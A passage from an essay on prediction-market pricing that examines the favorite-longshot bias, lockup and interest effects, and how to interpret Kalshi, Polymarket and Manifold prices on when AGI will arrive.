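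The paper calls this distortion modest, and for an event with a 40% chance it is less than a percentage point. But for an event with a 1% chance, the model puts the average belief at 5.4%. The model also gives beliefs the same spread at every probability, so for an event with a 5% chance, about a fifth of the traders hold beliefs below zero. The paper's reply is that these traders act just as other extreme skeptics would. The model describes the price scale as a whole decently, but it is a poor guide to what people think about very unlikely events. It also leaves out any taste for long odds, so it can't be used to separate misjudgment of the chances from enjoyment of long shots.

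Two other authors think the bias has little to do with psychology. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) studied offers on Polymarket and found that in the cheapest tenth of the market, traders who accept an existing offer pay 6.5% to 9% more than the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. He attributes this to a shortage of traders willing to post offers. Herman Bergring, in a thesis at Aalto University, interprets the bias as a liquidity premium created by price steps and fees.

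A wide spread is a good reason to read the midpoint instead of the last trade, but it doesn't fully explain the Kalshi results. Makers are on the favorable side of the spread and paid no fees in that period, yet those who bought at 10 cents or less still lost money on average. Their losses were significant on five of the six days for which Bürgi and colleagues chart returns. Price steps probably explain some of the worst losses, because every Kalshi price in the sample was a whole number of cents, so contracts with almost no chance of paying out couldn't trade below 1 cent. But price steps can't explain why takers also typically lost money between 11 and 20 cents, well above that minimum.

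### Markets without the bias

Not every real-money exchange shows this bias. Bürgi and colleagues cite work by Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz (2019) that found none in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa that charged no fees and capped stakes. Page and Clemen found no significant bias on Intrade close to expiry, whereas Kalshi does show a short-term bias.

Whelan's fee model can't explain the difference between Iowa and Kalshi, because in that model Kalshi's fees slightly lower longshot prices. A more plausible explanation is that different kinds of people trade on the two markets, but neither the Iowa result nor the Kalshi data tests this.

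On Kalshi, the bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but it also appeared in the fifth with the most trading.

### Whether automated traders have removed it

If automated traders were correcting these prices, the bias should have shrunk as Kalshi grew. Bürgi and colleagues see signs that it did. The slope of their fitted line, which measures how much worse cheap contracts do than expensive ones, fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025.

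The fitted line implies that YES contracts priced at 97 cents were underpriced by about 2.9 cents in 2024 and by only 0.2 cents in 2025. For YES contracts at 3 cents, the estimated overpricing rose slightly, from 1.6 cents to 1.8. Pricing improved only for expensive contracts, and the remaining error looks less like a classic favorite-longshot bias than a general tendency to overpay for YES.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) found the same tendency in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle as NO, and market makers collect the difference, which covers their losses to better-informed traders. The firms best placed to correct the price therefore earn part of their income from the error. Professional market makers generally trade by algorithm, so overpriced longshots can evidently persist alongside automated trading.

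Bürgi and colleagues suggest further reasons why competition has not eliminated the profits. Makers' returns on contracts at 50 cents or more average 2.6% but vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33%. They also think traders may not have known about the pattern. The amounts on offer are also small. In a Kalshi market on inflation six days before the data came out, $33.60 of YES contracts was available at the best price and $3,336 at one cent more. The small amounts seem the most convincing reason, because a trader can spread the risk over thousands of small bets but cannot place large bets where so little is for sale.

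## Reading market prices on when advanced AI will arrive

Markets on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task people can, have most of the problems described so far: distant deadlines, low prices and little money. They also have two problems of their own, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and its arrival could change what the winnings are worth.

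### What the contracts pay for

Kalshi and Polymarket both run contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, not on whether AGI exists. According to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the crypto wallet Solflare's listing of the Kalshi market, the longest contract pays YES if OpenAI announces by December 31, 2029 that it has attained AGI. Polymarket's rule is similar, though according to Struct's trading record, the 2025 version also accepted a statement from an official representative and allowed a consensus of credible reporting as evidence.

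Two sites that track Polymarket recorded the price of its 2026 contract, Orrery in May (*OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*) and ClearMarket in June (*Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*).

| OpenAI announces AGI | Date read | YES price | Position interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, before 2027 | spring 2026 | 15% | 3.50% (December 2026 rate) |
| Kalshi, before 2028 | spring 2026 | 26% | 3.50% (December 2026 rate) |
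| Kalshi, before 2030 | spring 2026 | 44% | 3.50% (December 2026 rate) |
| Polymarket, before 2027 | May 11, 2026 | 14% | none |
| Polymarket, before 2027 | June 3, 2026 | 12% | none |

Even an accurate price on these contracts could be a poor forecast of AGI. OpenAI might announce AGI early for the publicity, or build it and call it something else. If another company builds AGI first, the contract pays nothing.

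The interest traders forgo while their money is locked up explains little of Polymarket's 12%. With 211 days left and a 4% annual return available elsewhere, a trader certain of NO had reason to keep selling YES until it fell to about 2.2 cents. At 12 cents, she would have earned about 25% a year. Either traders thought an announcement was a real possibility, or few people were paying attention. The market was thin: ClearMarket put its total volume at $78,000, and Orrery showed $9,100 of liquidity and $10 of trading in a day. Even if a trader could have used all that liquidity to bet $9,100 on NO at May's price of 86 cents, winning would have earned her only about $1,480. The 2025 version drew $358,000 and about 1,000 traders, and late trades put NO at 99.9 cents.

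People do bet on AI questions that resolve quickly. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article in The Information, that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

The Kalshi prices also imply that the yearly chance of an announcement falls after 2026, whereas someone who expects AI progress to speed up would expect it to rise. The 15% chance for the rest of 2026 works out to roughly 18% to 24% a year, depending on which spring date is used. If nothing is announced before 2027, the prices imply a chance of about 13% a year from then on. Lockup can't explain the drop, because it inflates distant low prices more than near ones. The favorite-longshot bias could, because it makes the cheapest contract too expensive, though traders may also have had some reason to expect an announcement in 2026.

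Manifold's play-money markets define AGI in more varied ways, but this doesn't always make them easier to read. The creator of *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account during 2025, and traders had to discuss which other market's outcome theirs should copy. *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a published definition based on core cognitive abilities and leaves out physical skills. But "by" means "before" in this market, so the 2027 contract resolves NO if AGI is released in July 2027, and anyone who misses this will misread the forecast by a year.

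Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually come from surveys. Experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A market could hardly test numbers this small. On a contract running to 2050, a trader who was certain of NO and could earn 4% a year elsewhere would sell YES only above 61 cents if the market paid no interest, and only above about 11 cents if it paid Kalshi's current rate.

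### How the prices compare with recent forecasts

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

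The closest market price is Kalshi's 26% for an OpenAI announcement of AGI before 2028, but the forecast and the contract cover different events. The forecast covers any company, and its main evidence is an estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing. It also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas the contract resolves NO if a slowdown prevents the announcement. Suppose there is a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028, and OpenAI announces AGI before then in half of the cases where such AI arrives and in no others. The contract would then be worth 25 cents.

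The Kalshi price is also from spring, before most of the evidence that moved the forecast. Lockup matters much less here. With about 20 months to go, the no-trade band around 26 cents runs from about 21% to 28% if positions earn no interest, but is less than one percentage point wide if they earn 3.5%.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article on the news site Defense One, that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Readers can't compare that date directly with a market price, because an earliest plausible date doesn't give the probability that the event will happen by then.

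### A hypothetical four-year contract

Suppose YES on "AGI within four years" trades at 12 cents, and money invested elsewhere returns 4% a year. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to about $1.17 over four years, so buying YES is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the probability of AGI is above 0.12 × 1.17, or about 14%. NO costs 88 cents and pays at most $1, but the same 88 cents would grow to about $1.03 elsewhere, so even someone certain that AGI won't arrive would do better not to buy NO. The no-trade band therefore runs from 0 to about 14%.

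Interest on positions changes this a great deal:

| Position interest | No-trade band |
|---|---|
| none | 0% to 14.0% |
| 3.25% | 9.4% to 12.4% |
| 3.50% | 10.3% to 12.2% |

A 12-cent price is therefore fairly good evidence against a lower probability if the market pays interest, but nearly useless as such evidence if it doesn't. A quarter-point change in the interest rate moves the lower edge of the band by almost a percentage point. Kalshi's taker fee, 0.74 cents a share at this price, also widens the band at 3.25% interest to roughly 8.7% to 13.1%.

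People who follow AI closely may prefer shares in AI companies to Treasury bills. If they expect those shares to return 10% a year, the band runs from 0 to 15.5% even with interest at 3.25%.

The two sides also wait for different lengths of time. YES pays as soon as AGI arrives, but NO can't pay until the deadline has passed. If AGI would arrive after two years on average, a YES buyer who earns no interest needs to put the probability at only about 13%, instead of 14%. The NO buyer's calculation stays the same, so early payment encourages YES buyers but not the skeptics who might sell to them. This adds to the upward pressure on a low price.

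### What a dollar is worth after AGI

The calculation so far assumes that a dollar won is equally useful whatever happens. That is close enough to true for an election, but AGI might make everyone so rich that another dollar hardly matters, or it might kill the winner before they can spend the money.

Let a be the value to a trader of a dollar if AGI arrives, and b its value if it doesn't. Ignore waiting for a moment. If she buys YES at price p, she gains 1 − p dollars with probability q, and each is worth a. With probability 1 − q she loses p dollars, each worth b. She is indifferent between buying and not buying when

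p = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

To get the odds implied by her price, multiply the odds implied by her belief by a/b. The table shows the price someone who puts AGI at 30% would accept, and the belief that would lead someone to accept a price of 12 cents.

| Value of a dollar after AGI, relative to no AGI (a/b) | Price accepted with a 30% belief | Belief behind a 12-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.2 cents | 6.4% |
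| 1 | 30.0 cents | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.6 cents | 21.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 cents | 57.7% |
| 0 (extinction) | 0 cents | none short of certainty |

These differences are much larger than the ones caused by lockup, and no one can look up a/b the way they can look up an interest rate. If most traders thought a dollar would keep a tenth of its value if AGI arrived, a price of 12 cents would be compatible with AGI being more likely than not.

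The two distortions also combine. In the hypothetical contract without interest, someone with a 30% belief should be eager to buy at 12 cents. But if a dollar after AGI is worth a third as much to her, she should act as though her belief were 12.5%, which is inside the no-trade band, so she doesn't buy.

Some people would need money more after AGI, and those who buy YES as insurance push its price up. Someone who expects AI to take her job might willingly pay more than the odds justify, and so might an organization that responds to disasters. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whose organization, Sentinel, estimates the risk of large-scale catastrophes, mentions this use in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026). He writes that if an insurer sold cover against catastrophe at, say, 5 cents on the dollar, groups like his could have more money when one struck.

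It is hard to say which effect is larger, but current markets are too small for people to buy much insurance. A worker who wanted $100,000 of cover would need 100,000 YES shares, costing $12,000 at 12 cents each. That $12,000 is more than the total liquidity in Polymarket's AGI market in May.

The distortion also depends on how the contract resolves. If OpenAI can trigger a payout with a press release while life goes on as before, a dollar is worth about the same either way, and a/b stays near 1. A contract that pays only when AI has transformed the economy would address a more useful question, but its price would be more distorted because the winners would have less use for the money. A trader who plans to sell next month doesn't need to care what money will be worth after AGI, but she does need to find a buyer, who may care.

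### What interest rates can add

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), look for the same change in the value of money in the bond market. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, lenders want a higher return before they will give up spending today. A textbook version of the relation is

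real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth,

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1, expecting growth of 10% a year rather than 2% would raise the rate by eight percentage points. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it by five. Long-term real rates were far below such levels when Halperin and colleagues first made the argument in 2023, and they inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

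This evidence is attractive because the bond market is enormous and bond prices don't depend on a ruling about what counts as AGI. But bond traders may not think about AGI at all, in which case low rates reflect neglect rather than a considered forecast. Chow and colleagues can answer that anyone who knows better could profit by betting that rates will rise. That argument works reasonably well for a boom, since rates would rise as others caught on, but less well for extinction, where the main way to benefit is to borrow now and spend the money beforehand. Even with a boom, the bet might take years to pay off, and a few believers with limited capital can't move a market of that size.

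Traders in AGI contracts have at least thought about the question, but they have very little money at stake. So a low long-term interest rate is weak evidence against a widely expected AI boom, and it doesn't show whether 12% is the right price for a particular contract. If investors started taking AGI seriously, the outside return would rise and the no-trade band on long contracts would widen.

### Sempere's hurdles and his hundred questions

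Sempere had raised several of these problems in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). Many of the questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, "don't resolve until it's already too late". People asked "will we get unimaginable wealth?" have an incentive to answer no, because the reward for a correct answer is worth less to them if the answer is yes. The terms are also vague, and his colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI".

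He doesn't think there is a clean way around late resolution. Question writers can ask about nearer events that stand in for the distant one, but then readers have to trust the link between them. They can also ask what another group will predict in a year's time, but that makes the forecast less direct. A high forecast of danger may also prompt people to reduce it, which would make the forecast look wrong later.

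He also points out that if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who always predicts about 0% will usually have a better record than someone who predicts 2%, until the catastrophe happens. For rare events, a good track record is therefore weak evidence that a low price isn't too low.

He favored handling vague terms by asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, as a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had done. This costs more, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull. He still thought forecasting did "OK" compared with other ways of making sense of AI, such as books, think-tank reports and online arguments.

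Sempere later suggested creating 100 questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. Pundits who dismiss AI progress and those who promote it would then both have a financial incentive to correct their views. Funders could also commit money in advance. For example, they could agree to release $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage, or earlier, once a trusted forecast puts the probability of such an attack at 5%, 50% or 75%.

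Prices on extinction would mean nothing, as one reader pointed out, because nobody would put up real money to back a position "they literally cannot win". The reader had seen people bet against AI extinction for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". The same problem weakens questions such as whether the world's population will fall by a tenth, because the most likely cause might leave nobody able to collect. It matters much less for a question about a billion-dollar cyberattack, because the winners could still spend their money afterwards. Most of the hundred questions could be of that kind.

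The 5% trigger is more worrying because a long-dated contract that pays no interest can stay at 5% even when every skeptic thinks the event is impossible, and people who want the funding released would have a reason to buy YES. Traders seem to have pushed the Second Coming contract toward 5% for a smaller reward. A million dollars of liquidity would make such a push more expensive, but paying interest on traders' positions would do more to correct the low prices. The same $100 million, invested at 4%, could fund 4% annual interest on $100 million of positions.

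Sempere himself doubts that this is the best use of $100 million and would rather fund particular forecasting organizations. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) adds that shares are much more liquid than prediction markets, so people with a view about the world should consider trading shares based on it. This makes sense for AI, but it draws away some of the people whose trades would have improved the AGI prices.

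### A procedure for reading an AI price

1. Read the rule before the price. Check who decides, what counts as AGI, whether another company's success would count, and whether "by 2027" includes 2027.

2. Work out when the money is likely to come back, which may be well before the formal deadline. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* ran to the end of 2027, but a stock-market listing could settle it at any time.

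3. Find out whether the contract itself pays interest. Kalshi's general rate and Polymarket's selective rewards lead to very different bands.

4. Look at the offers on both sides, not only the headline figure. In early November 2026, Polymarket showed a 7% chance that Anthropic's valuation would land between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. YES cost 11.1 cents to buy and NO cost 96.8, so a YES holder could sell for only about 3.2 cents. The 7% was the midpoint of a very wide gap. Then check how many dollars it would take to move the price, since a total volume figure says nothing about what is for sale now.

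5. Compute the no-trade band, using an outside return that suits the likely traders, and add the fee. If the band runs down to zero, treat the price as an upper limit on what YES buyers will pay and not as evidence that the event has that probability. For transformative AI, repeat the calculation with a dollar worth half as much after the event, and again with it worth twice as much.

6. Where there is a choice, prefer a contract that pays within months, trades well away from 0 and 1, or belongs to a set of mutually exclusive outcomes that traders can convert into cash. A question about the next model or this year's benchmark scores tells you less about AGI, but its price is easier to trust.

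7. Compare the result with forecasts from people who have no money at stake, after matching the event, the deadline and any conditions. These avoid lockup and the changing value of money, but they can be badly wrong too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.
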